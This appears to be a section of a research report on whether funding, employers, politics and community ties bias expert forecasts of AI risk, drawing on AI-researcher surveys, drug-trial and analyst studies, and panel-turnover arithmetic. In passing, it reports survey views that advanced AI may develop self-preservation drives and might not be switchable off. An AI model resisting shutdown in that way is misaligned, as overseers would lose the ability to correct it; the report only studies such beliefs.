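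The Forecasting Research Institute's three-year Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is well suited to this design because it collects each expert's main affiliation at enrolment. It would also need to record when experts change affiliation, and enough of them would have to do so.

An analyst can make the same comparison for institutes that change funders, and the best cases are those where the money stops for reasons unrelated to the research. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, so did a philanthropic fund that had supported work on AI risk. An analyst could compare what its grantees wrote before and after the collapse with what similar institutes wrote over the same period. The comparison group is essential because OpenAI released ChatGPT that same month, which gave everyone a reason to reconsider their views, whoever funded them.

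A survey team could randomly assign a company's employees to answer either under their own names or anonymously. This makes the two groups similar, so a large gap between their answers would show that some people hide their real estimates in public. The experiment would not detect an employer's influence on people who have sincerely adopted its view.

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts in the Delphi study of AI risks gave their ratings anonymously. Anonymity probably reduced the pressure on them, but nobody can tell by how much because there are no signed ratings to compare.

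Employees may also distrust a promise of anonymity, especially if only four people in the company share their job title. A survey can protect them by having each person toss a coin in private, answer "yes" on heads and tell the truth on tails, so a "yes" doesn't reveal any one person's view. If 62% say yes, about 50 points come from people who tossed heads and the other 12 from the half who answered truthfully, which means that about 24% of staff hold the view. But with 400 people, the margin of error is nearly 10 points either way, more than twice that of a direct question.

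### What surveys of AI researchers show

O'Donovan and colleagues compared answers from researchers in firms, universities and the public sector, expecting their different incentives to affect what they said. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI, as we would expect if company money influenced their answers.

Some of the other results are harder for the same sceptic to explain. When researchers wrote down what most worried them about AI, 7% of those at firms named hype, against 4% of the others, and 9% named the impact on jobs, against 7%. Companies profit from hype and get bad publicity from mass unemployment, so the sceptic would expect their staff to name both less often. The hype result is ambiguous, though, because the category included complaints about people who see AI as evil, and companies benefit when their staff say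 the danger is exaggerated. The answers on environmental damage are closer to what the sceptic would expect, since about 2% of university researchers named it and almost nobody at firms did.

The sectors hardly differed on several questions. Similar shares thought that most people do not understand AI's potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Even on training data, where companies have a great deal of money at stake, 43% of industry researchers and 47% of academics wanted AI companies to use only text and images whose creators had given explicit permission.

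Beliefs about the technology predicted some worries better than employers did. Among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most mental tasks) was inevitable, 2% named hype as a worry, compared with 10% of those who disagreed. That gap is more than twice as wide as the one between sectors. Employers may still influence whether researchers hold that belief.

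The London team used simple tests of the difference between two percentages, without adjusting for field, seniority or country. Comparing sectors on all 51 of its categories of worry at the usual 5% significance threshold should produce two or three significant differences by luck. The hype result is strong enough that luck is an unlikely explanation, but the two-point gap on jobs may be due to luck.

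In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was at least 5% in both industry and academia. This counts against the idea that only people outside the companies are worried, and fits Alexander's argument that company money did not create the worry. But "at least 5%" is only a lower bound, so the median could be 5% in one group and 10% in the other.

LEAP divides its experts into computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the white paper on its first three surveys, compares every pair of groups on 68 forecasts. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that this is about what chance would produce, and that the result casts doubt on the popular belief that industry staff expect faster progress than economists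 do.

The conclusion is reasonable but slightly too strong. At a 5% threshold, chance alone should produce about 20 significant results. If the comparisons were independent, 32 or more would occur only about 1% of the time, but they are far from independent. The 68 forecasts come from 14 questions, and someone who expects rapid progress by 2027 will usually expect it by 2030 too. The result is compatible with no differences between the groups or with a few small ones.

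The panel could also have missed moderate differences. With 76 computer scientists and 76 industry staff, the gap between the groups must be nearly half a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread, for a typical test to have an 80% chance of finding it. The industry group was also broad, and only 20 of the 76 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the people invited to the panel but 8% of those who responded, so they were about 40% as likely as other invitees to take part.

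All these forecasts concerned AI's progress and uses, such as its share of drug sales or working hours. People who agree about those can still disagree about danger. The panel was asked about danger in May and June 2026. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a 10% chance that by 2100 an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. But the Forecasting Research Institute combined all the experts' answers in its summary of that survey. A breakdown by employer would be more useful for detecting drift than any of the earlier results.

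A second forecasting study found a clear difference between economists and AI experts on economic growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry and 25 AI policy researchers what would happen to the American economy if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The median economist expected annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, and the median AI expert, from industry or policy, expected 5.3%.

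The AI experts were also gloomier about workers. In the same scenario, they expected 8% unemployment, against the economists' 6%, and expected labour to receive 40% of national income, against 45%. Someone who merely wanted to advertise AI would have little reason to add those forecasts. The AI experts may be optimistic about their own product, but it seems more likely that they expect bigger effects of every kind, perhaps because they know the technology better or because they overrate it.

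Without the assumption of rapid progress, the two groups forecast 2050 growth of 2.5% and 3.0%. Across the study, Karger and colleagues found that differences between groups were small compared with disagreement within them. Most of their results combine industry staff with policy researchers, so they cannot show how working for a company affects forecasts. The survey took about eight hours, and only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted finished it.

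Funders are harder to study than employers. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* comes closest to studying funders because it records ties to effective altruism, including funding. These ties were twice as common among respondents (28%) as among invitees (14%). Giving respondents with these ties less weight barely changed the overall results.

That is mildly reassuring, but the method would detect only large differences. The adjustment cut the group's share from 28% to 12%, so if its members gave probabilities 10 points higher than everyone else, the average would fall by only 1.6 points. The category also combines people with funding ties, people who endorse the movement and anyone whose work focuses on AI safety. A sceptical professor with one old grant and a committed activist with none would both count. The panel would have to record funding ties separately from endorsement of the movement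 to test whether funding affects the answers.

In surveys that ask about danger, the widest gap is between safety researchers and everyone else. In Field's survey, academics and industry staff differed far less from each other. Safety research is also the job people are most likely to choose because of their existing beliefs about the danger. The surveys therefore give little support to the idea that a company salary makes researchers dismiss the risk, but they can't rule out a moderate effect, and they barely test the effect of grants.

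### Drug trials and stock analysts

Medicine and finance have better evidence about the influence of money, because researchers there can compare hundreds of similar judgments and often check them against results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) combined studies of drug and device research for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that a treatment worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. At the first ratio, if 50 of every 100 non-sponsored studies reported that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

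Poor technique does not seem to explain this. Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most standard measures of quality, and sponsored studies did somewhat better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who was getting which treatment. Even when its trials are well run, a sponsor can make its drug look good by testing it against a weak rival or leaving disappointing trials unpublished. Sponsors may also fund trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work, which would be selection rather than bias.

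Conclusions that don't match the results are harder to excuse. The conclusions of sponsored studies were 0.83 times as likely as those of other studies to agree with the study's own results. This suggests reading the results in an AI lab's safety report before the summary, and asking who chose the tests.

Finance offers a closer parallel to the problem of selection. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, Michaely and Womack (1999) studied companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Each company had paid an investment bank to manage the sale of its shares, and analysts at that bank could then advise investors to buy them. Soon after the sale, these analysts issued about 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other banks. Over the following year, the shares they recommended performed more than 15 percentage points worse than those recommended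 by unconnected analysts.

To check whether banks with clients simply employed worse analysts, Michaely and Womack compared each bank's advice about its clients with its advice about other companies. For most banks, the advice about clients was worse. Because each comparison was within one bank, the business relationship is the most likely explanation. A similar test for AI would compare how an evaluation firm treats the laboratories that pay it with how it treats those that don't, to see whether it is gentler with the ones that pay.

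Career incentives can have the same effect without any client. Hong and Kubik followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 or so brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000 for *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003). Accurate forecasters tended to move to more prestigious firms. But among analysts of similar accuracy, the most optimistic were about 90% more likely than the others to move up, and nearly 40% less likely to move down. When analysts covered companies whose shares their own firm had helped to sell, their career moves depended more on optimism and less on accuracy.

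These careers show how bias can persist without anyone ordering it. A firm promotes the people whose forecasts it likes, and their junior colleagues notice. AI companies and safety charities could both do this, each rewarding a different answer. The pressure may be even stronger on forecasts of extinction, because analysts' forecasts could at least be checked against the next earnings report, whereas nobody could be promoted after correctly predicting extinction.

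The size of these effects does not carry over to AI. Drug companies nearly always want the drug to work, and banks want their clients' shares to sell, but an AI company can gain from either reassurance or alarm. Multiplying a laboratory's risk estimate by 1.27 would therefore not correct it for bias. Evidence from medicine and finance does show that money can noticeably bias the judgments of trained professionals, even when their methods look sound.

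### Who pays for AI research and for AI risk research

Companies spend far more on AI than anyone else. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together made $448.2 billion of capital investments in 2025. Much of that paid for data centres and chips rather than research, and some had nothing to do with AI, but the total does show how large a financial stake these companies have in the technology.

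Research into AI's dangers has far smaller budgets. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. The five companies' capital investment that year was about 11,000 times that amount.

Governments, companies and charities also jointly fund some of this work. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Its backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business as well as public bodies and philanthropists. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. A university researcher with one of these grants may be studying the dangers of a product with money that comes partly from the company that makes it.

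Philanthropic donors can have ties to AI companies. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major donor to work on AI risk, led that round. Both men therefore had a stake in an AI company as well as a concern about AI. Sorting researchers into "company-funded" and "charity-funded" would miss these ties.

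How much a researcher depends on an employer or funder matters more than these totals. An engineer who could get a similar job at three other companies next month risks little by annoying an employer. Someone whose institute gets 80% of its income from one foundation has more to lose, even if the sums are far smaller. But an engineer with a large shareholding still gains from the company's success after leaving.

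Surveys also pay their respondents, but these payments are less likely to bias the answers. LEAP offers experts $2,000 for a full year of participation, regardless of what they forecast, plus prizes for accuracy. The payment may affect who takes part, but it gives experts no reason to prefer a high or low estimate.

### What a disclosure must contain

A useful disclosure states the amount, the conditions and the dates, so that readers can judge how much an assessor stood to lose by giving an unwelcome answer. The table shows what an invented policy institute might write.

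| | Too vague | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | "A foundation supported this work." | "The foundation gave $900,000, which was 60% of our income in 2026." |
| Conditions | "The views are our own." | "The foundation chose the topic and read a draft, but could not change or delay the report." |
| Dates | "We have received past support." | "The grant runs from March 2025 to February 2027. We will apply for renewal this autumn." |

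The amount of funding means little without its share of the recipient's income, since $900,000 could sustain a small institute but make little difference to a large university. The conditions should include any power to stop publication and any agreement not to criticise a former employer. Dates matter because a grant that ended five years ago exerts less pressure than one up for renewal next month.

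Published disclosures often fall short of this. Karger and colleagues state that a grant from Open Philanthropy funded their research, but their funding note doesn't give the amount, conditions or dates. They are much more precise about payments to respondents, reporting that economists and AI experts received $100 an hour for between five and ten hours.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is even vaguer about competing interests, stating that some panellists "may hold positions" in organisations with an interest in the results. That is almost certainly true of 272 experts from universities, companies, governments and charities, but readers can't use it unless they know which panellists hold those positions, in which organisations, and how they answered.

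Good disclosures let readers calculate how much conflicts of interest could matter. Suppose 100 experts estimate a risk and 30 of them have ties to AI companies. A reader who distrusts those 30 can set their answers aside and use the other 70 to work out the range in which the panel's median could fall. If the 30 honestly believed the risk was very low, the median for all 100 would be the 20th-lowest answer among the 70. If they believed it was very high, the median would be the 50th-lowest. If those two answers are 4% and 7%, the company ties make little practical difference, but if they are 1% and 30%, the panel's median depends heavily on whether the 30 were candid.

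## Test whether politics and community membership predict the answers

Surveys of AI researchers seldom ask about politics, so readers usually can't compare liberal and conservative respondents the way they can compare respondents with different employers. *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) is an exception. In the spring of 2022, Bao emailed 29,655 scientists at American institutions who had written AI papers. About 8% answered, and Bao analysed 2,199 of the replies.

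### Political views among AI scientists

Respondents placed themselves on a five-point scale from liberal to conservative, once for social issues and once for economic ones. They also rated how likely AI was to have various effects, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 7 ("certain"). Bao's risk score averaged the ratings for worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty, and job losses. The benefit score covered the economy, health, national security, and the fight against terrorism.

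More conservative scientists saw less risk and more benefit. The table gives Bao's standardised coefficients, which show how many standard deviations a score changes when conservatism rises by one standard deviation and the other factors in the analysis stay the same.

| | Risk score | Benefit score |
|---|---|---|
| Economic conservatism | −0.07 | +0.10 |
| Social conservatism | −0.11 | +0.10 |

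These effects are small. The risk score had a standard deviation of 1.1, so a rise of one standard deviation in social conservatism went with a fall of about 0.12 points on the seven-point scale. Even the expected gap between a scientist at the liberal end of both political scales and one at the conservative end of both is only about 0.8 points.

The average respondent was left of centre, at 2.2 on social issues and 2.6 on economic ones, where 3 is the midpoint. If the average scientist were at the midpoint on both scales and the relationship between politics and risk scores stayed the same, the average risk score would fall from 4.8 to about 4.7, so this lean would inflate the profession's estimate of the risks only slightly.

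Scientists' attention to political news predicted their risk scores (coefficient 0.16) better than either political scale did. Perhaps people learn from the news how governments and companies misuse AI, or perhaps people who worry about power and inequality read more of it. All the variables Bao measured, including age, sex, field and politics, together explained only about 10% of the variation in risk scores.

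The choice of harms probably affected the results too. American liberals already worry about inequality and the concentration of power, while conservatives have traditionally worried about national security and terrorism. If Bao had asked about censorship by AI companies or about losing a technological race to China, conservatives might have seen more risk than liberals. None of the questions was about extinction, so the coefficients can't show whether politics affects estimates of existential risk. The survey also ended about seven months before ChatGPT's release, when AI was a much smaller political issue.

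Bao also sorted respondents into groups with similar ratings. In the dissertation, 21% saw high risks and low benefits, and this group was the most liberal. Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard published a journal version in 2025, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that it put only 9.5% of scientists in the equivalent group. The group with middling views was 9% in the dissertation and 28.8% in the journal version. Both versions describe the same survey, so the differences presumably come from the sorting method. The share who saw both high risks and high benefits was about 41% in each version, so that figure is safer to quote.

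### Political bias in other professions

Researchers have tested for political bias more directly in finance. Tsoutsoura (2021), in a summary of *Partisan Professionals*, writes that a good test requires researchers to see each person's decisions, know that person's party, and compare people of different parties doing the same task in the same environment.

Credit rating analysts meet all three. They judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and several analysts often rate the same company. *Partisan Professionals* (Kempf and Tsoutsoura, 2019) matched analysts to voter records and compared Democrats and Republicans who covered the same company in the same quarter, so the company's finances could not explain a difference between them. Analysts who did not belong to the president's party lowered ratings more often. Democratic and Republican analysts also diverged sharply around the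 2016 election. The 2021 version of the paper reports that these differences affected market prices.

The comparison helps separate politics from temperament. If Democrats were simply more cautious, they would lower more ratings under every president, so a gap that reverses when the presidency changes parties is much harder to explain without politics. The comparison doesn't show which analysts were wrong, since the president's supporters may have been too lenient or the opponents too harsh.

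The same test would work for AI if a panel recorded its members' politics and surveyed them before and after a change of president. Bao's survey took place under a single president, so it can't show whether the gap would have reversed. Even a reversal could reflect a change in the actual danger, because a new president may change AI policy.

Another advantage of economic forecasts is that researchers can check them against results. *Partisan Bias in Professional Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Kay, Lakdawala and Ryngaert, studies economists who answer the Wall Street Journal's regular forecasting survey. Lakdawala says the researchers identified the politics of 122 out of more than 300 economists from donations, voter registration and work for partisan groups. When a Republican was president, Republican economists predicted growth 0.3–0.4 percentage points higher than Democratic economists did,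 a difference of about 10–15% of the average growth rate in the period.

The Republicans' forecasts were less accurate when their party held the presidency, so a better understanding of its policies probably doesn't explain their optimism. They may still have been sincere. Republicans became more optimistic when tax cuts were prominent in public debate, according to the abstract reproduced on the blog Wash Park Prophet (2025). This suggests they really believed tax cuts would produce more growth than Democrats expected. The 122 economists may be more partisan than their colleagues, since the party of someone who donates is easier to identify.

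Kay and colleagues found no such gap for quantities that are easier to forecast. They explain this with a model in which forecasters combine their prior beliefs with noisy evidence. In the simplest model of this kind, the forecast is

*w* × evidence + (1 − *w*) × prior belief,

where *w* = *P*/(*P* + *N*). Here *P* is the variance of the prior belief, which is large when the forecaster is unsure of it, and *N* is the variance of the noise in the evidence. Suppose one economist starts out expecting 3% growth, another starts out expecting 2%, and both see the same data. If *N* is a ninth of *P*, then *w* is 0.9 and their final forecasts are only 0.1 points apart. If *N* is nine times *P*, then *w* is 0.1 and they are still 0.9 points apart.

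Evidence about existential risk is far noisier than evidence about next year's growth. If the model is roughly right, two experts who start with very different beliefs about AI could read the same papers and still disagree almost as much as before. Those starting beliefs could come from politics, but also from a teacher, a first job or a favourite book.

### The disputed immigration experiment

Some researchers have also looked for political bias in the research process. In one experiment, 71 teams with 158 members received the same data and had to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before the teams began, the organisers asked members whether they wanted tougher or more relaxed immigration laws. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

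In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) conclude that the teams' politics affected their results. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were negative and statistically significant, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams' estimates. Average estimates differed little in the raw data (−0.019 against 0.014), but the gap was 0.085 after adjusting for the teams' academic disciplines, experience and size. A gap of 0.085 equals the distance between the 16th and 63rd percentiles of the estimates.

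Five analysis choices accounted for about two-thirds of this gap. An earlier analysis, which Breznau co-wrote, had found that researchers' characteristics did not explain the results. Borjas and Breznau reply that the earlier analysis held the teams' modelling choices constant, which removed the route by which ideology affected the results. An analyst who adjusts for AI researchers' expectations of human-level AI can make the same mistake.

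*Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reproduces the numbers behind this finding but argues that they depend on a coding error. Borjas and Breznau adjusted for discipline by comparing teams within the same category. A team that is alone in its category has no comparison, so its results don't affect the estimated effect of ideology. According to Auspurg and Brüderl, this effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams whose results contradicted the hypothesis, and the effect is no longer statistically significant once those teams are included.

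The critics also analysed the data in many other ways. In 81 of 84 models, the effect of ideology was statistically indistinguishable from zero, according to Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*. The other three were Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants. In their reply, *A lack of robustness in robustness checking*, Borjas and Breznau call the claim of a coding error "simply false" and say the critics have presented nothing that requires a correction.

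The critics chose which alternatives to try, so the count of 81 out of 84 partly reflects their choices. Still, a gap that is tiny in the raw data and depends on how the analyst groups four teams is weak evidence of bias. The studies of credit analysts and economic forecasters are stronger evidence that politics affects professional judgment.

A commenter on the Stats and Society post points out that it is unclear which result a supporter of immigration would have wanted, because some libertarians favour immigration partly in the hope that it will weaken support for social programmes. This problem is greater for AI, since a conservative might dismiss the risk of extinction as an excuse for regulation or take it seriously out of distrust of technology companies. Analysts should therefore write down which answer they expect each side to prefer before they look at the data.

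### What shared beliefs about AI predict

AI researchers also belong to intellectual communities, whose members read the same authors, attend the same events and often hire one another. Surveys rarely record these ties, but they do record the beliefs that tend to go with them.

In the London survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence was inevitable and 24% disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or the control of AI as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. O'Donovan and colleagues caution that their test shows only a difference in proportions and can't establish a cause. Some of the link also follows logically, since someone who thinks such machines may never exist has less reason to fear losing control of them.

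The researchers who thought it inevitable were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. This is evidence against treating them as a single alarmed community. The same belief seems to make some people afraid and others impatient. Even among those who hold it, about 95% named some other worry first.

Field found two clusters of opinion among the 111 people in his survey. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. The other group saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation.

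Clusters like these would appear if each community taught its members a complete set of opinions, but also if everyone reasoned alone and consistently. Someone who thinks AI is a tool without goals, for example, would also conclude that it has no reason to resist being turned off. So opinions that have little to do with AI's danger are more informative. If people who agree about the danger also agree about those, a shared culture is a likelier explanation.

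Field's survey allows one such comparison. He asked whether some AI systems, now or in future, might have a welfare of their own that people should care about, which is a separate question from whether they are dangerous. On a five-point scale, safety researchers averaged 4.29, academics 3.29 and industry staff 3.21. That is a sizeable gap, although Field writes that support for the idea was similar across groups. It fits the idea that safety researchers share a wider outlook, but the survey included only about ten of them.

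O'Donovan and colleagues, citing a 2024 study of the safety community's culture by Shazeda Ahmed and others, argue that the field has put existential and speculative risks ahead of more immediate ones that fall unequally on different people. If so, a newcomer may learn which dangers count as serious before learning how likely any of them is. But that would happen in any research community, including the one that studies the social harms of technology. It is evidence of where a community's attention goes, but much weaker evidence about whether its estimates are too high.

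### Whether knowledge leads to concern

People who know more about AI safety tend to be more worried about AI. Field asked respondents how well they knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising systems that become more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. The respondents who knew the term may have learned from studying the problem why an off switch could fail, or they may have studied it because they were already worried.

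If researchers who already worry about AI are more likely to read the safety literature, that alone could produce a large gap in worry between readers and non-readers. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 researchers are worried. Half of those 100 and a tenth of the other 900 read the literature, and nobody changes their mind. Of the 140 readers, 50 (36%) are worried, compared with 50 of the 860 non-readers (6%). Readers are about six times as likely to be worried, even though the reading had no effect.

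Field's 15% also comes from a small group. Roughly 26 people, about 23% of his respondents, knew the term that well, and about four of them agreed with the statement about turning AI off. If all ten or so safety researchers were in this group and none of them agreed, then about 25% of the remaining 16 would have agreed. That would still be lower than 41%, but the difference would be only two or three people.

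The best way to separate the two explanations is to choose at random who is given more knowledge, and Field tried this on a small scale. He assigned each respondent one of four short texts. In one, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, explained the dangers. Two were warnings by other writers, and the fourth was an ordinary news article that did not mention extinction. Respondents rated the same statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to show that the texts had any effect.

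This counts against the idea that a single good argument is enough to convert sceptics. It is only weak evidence about the effects of longer study, since each text took less than five minutes to read. Only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a modest effect.

Longer exposure can change people's estimates, as it did for the Harvard audience that heard Nate Soares speak. But a persuasive speaker can raise an audience's estimates whether or not the danger is real. To test the effect of knowledge rather than persuasion, a university could add a unit on AI safety to a compulsory course, covering the best arguments on both sides, and compare the students' views with those of the previous year's class. Because every student would have to take the unit, existing worries could not determine who learned the material.

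Belonging to the safety community may explain why some people put the risk at 30% or more, but it doesn't explain the 5% median in the AI Impacts survey well, because respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same figure.

### Values or facts

If experts disagree about AI because they want different things, more evidence won't resolve the disagreement. Values should affect what people recommend, but not how likely they think an event is. Two people can both put the risk of extinction at 5% and disagree about whether to stop AI development because one cares more about the diseases AI might cure. When political or moral outlook predicts experts' probability estimates, readers have more reason to suspect that values have influenced those estimates.

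*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) investigates which kind of disagreement is more common. The researchers used several language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones from different speakers and had the models identify where each pair conflicted. If settling one disagreement would also settle another, they counted only the first as a root disagreement.

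The table shows how the root disagreements divided in three debates, except that the figure for values in the debate about relationships is a share of all disagreements, not just root ones. In the other two debates, disagreements about definitions make up the remainder.

| Type | Example | Extinction | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | Could many good AI systems make a disaster recoverable? | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
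| Forecasts | Will AI's abilities grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up? | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current or past facts | Does the history of countermeasures apply to disasters that allow no second chance? | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | Can talking to an AI be worth as much as human company? | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% of all disagreements |

In the extinction debate, about two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes and forecasts, and about a ninth concerned values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientists near opposite ends of this debate, both treat extinction as unacceptable but disagree about whether dangerous abilities will arrive gradually and whether people could recover from a failure. By contrast, speakers who disagreed about AI companions often differed over what makes a relationship good.

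Speakers often leave their values unstated, so an analysis of what they said could miss moral conflicts. Koçak and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the models fill in unstated premises, and 42.5% of the value premises they found were unstated. They also cite an earlier project in which experts with opposing views worked through their differences over several months. That project also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes, although the experts' views hardly converged.

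The result applies to guests on one podcast, whose host likes technical subjects. It also describes the arguments people give in public, which, as Koçak and colleagues acknowledge, may differ from the reasoning that produced their opinions. Someone who dislikes regulation may come to believe that AI will improve slowly, and someone who distrusts technology companies may come to believe the opposite. The models would classify their disagreement as one about forecasts, even if politics had produced both beliefs.

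## Separate changes of mind from changes of membership

Suppose a panel on AI risk has 50 members from industry, whose estimates average 10%, and 50 academics, whose estimates average 4%. The panel's mean is 7%. A year later it has 30 industry members and 70 academics, and the mean has fallen to 5.8%, although nobody has changed their mind. A newspaper might wrongly report that experts have become less worried.

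This is composition change, a shift in a group's average caused by a change in its membership. It can affect a median even more. If every industry member says 10% and every academic says 4%, the panel's median falls from 7% to 4%. Composition change can also hide a real change of mind. If everyone had raised their estimate by 1.2 points while the membership changed, the mean would have stayed at 7%.

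An organiser who wants a panel that is less worried about AI danger can therefore get one by replacing a few members when their terms end, without putting pressure on anyone.

### Splitting a change in two

To separate the two kinds of change, an analyst sorts people into those who answered both times, those who left and those who joined. Then

change in the panel's mean = (*S*₂ − *S*₁) + *j*(*J* − *S*₂) − *l*(*L* − *S*₁).

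*S*₁ and *S*₂ are the average estimates of the people who answered both times, at the first and second dates. *L* is the average estimate of those who left, and *l* is their share of the first panel. *J* is the average estimate of those who joined, and *j* is their share of the second panel. The first bracket is individual change, and the rest is composition change.

In the example, 20 industry members left and 20 academics joined. The 80 people who stayed averaged 6.25% both times, so individual change is zero. Composition change is 0.2 × (4 − 6.25) − 0.2 × (10 − 6.25), or −1.2 points, which accounts for the whole fall.

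The formula requires data on who answered each time, and most published reports give only averages. Readers who have an average for each group can do a rougher version of the calculation by keeping the groups at their original proportions. In this example, weighting industry and academia equally in both years gives 7% both times. This removes the effect of changes in the mix of employers, but it misses turnover within each group, such as worried academics replacing calm ones.

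Turnover can change a panel's average forecast more when its members disagree more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to disagreement between people and the other half to each person's own uncertainty. Replacing members could therefore easily move its averages.

### What the panel's matched answers show

A matched panel asks the same people the same question at two dates, so changes in membership can't affect the comparison. LEAP asked a matched panel about AI's impact on society by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026. Members spread their probabilities over Nate Silver's ten-level scale for ranking technologies, which puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture at level 9.

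Counting every expert who answered in either round, the average estimate of the chance that AI reaches at least level 8 rose from 63% to 70%. Some experts answered only once, so part of that rise could come from a change in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, going from 7.18 to 7.25.

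These are real changes of mind, but they are modest. About 74% of the 264 stayed within one level of their first answer. Of the rest, 15% of the 264 (roughly 40 people) moved up by more than a level and 11% (roughly 29) moved down by more than a level. If large moves in each direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would still happen more than a fifth of the time, so the large moves alone are weak evidence of a general shift.

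The levels that people considered most likely give a clearer picture for superforecasters. Their most common choice moved from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026. Among matched experts, the share choosing "technology of the century" grew from 38% to 53%, although some of those who switched to it may have come down from a higher level.

Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts, which cut the gap between the groups from 0.36 levels to 0.17. Pressure from AI employers is a poor explanation for this, since the group with less at stake moved more. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than company leaders had, so they may have been catching up. But superforecasters and experts also read the same news, and a shared mood could have moved them in the same direction.

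### People who leave and people who stay

Matched results describe only the people who stayed. LEAP launched with 339 experts and 60 superforecasters, so the matched group is about two-thirds of the original panel. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives an early sign of who was missing. It received answers from 57 of the panel's 76 industry professionals (75%) and 60 of its 68 economists (88%). Skipping one survey isn't the same as leaving, and a gap that wide between two of the four expert groups could be due to chance. If the gap persisted, though, industry's views would count for less in the panel's averages.

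A reader can calculate how different the missing experts would have to be to overturn the result. If a third of the experts are missing from the matched group, they would have to have lowered their answers by 0.40 levels on average to cancel the 0.20 rise among those who stayed. That would be a large move in the opposite direction, but it could happen if people who decide that AI is a fad stop filling in monthly surveys about it.

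The Institute could test for this by comparing the 2025 answers of people who later left with those of people who stayed. A large difference would be a warning. Similar answers would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the two groups' views could have diverged afterwards.

Taking part may also change people's views, because a professor who answers detailed questions about AI every month will probably think about it more than her colleagues do. To test this, the organisers could put the 2040 question to a new group of similar experts who have never taken part.

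The matched question was about impact, which could be good or bad, so the results don't show whether experts have become more afraid. LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, could serve as a baseline for measuring fear. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The highlights of that wave don't include a repeated question, and neither do the highlights of the tenth wave in the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

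If the Institute repeats the catastrophe question, readers should check which belief has changed. Suppose an expert accepts both of those figures and gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance. Her overall estimate is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1%, or 2%. If she later gives rapid progress a 50% chance, her estimate rises to 3%. She is more worried because she now thinks rapid progress is more likely, although she thinks each kind of progress is as dangerous as before.

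A change in membership can even decide whether a forecast comes true. One LEAP question is about the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Suppose 45 out of 100 members think it does, and then 15 of the other 55 leave. The 45 are now a 53% majority of the remaining 85, although neither AI nor anyone's opinion of it has changed.

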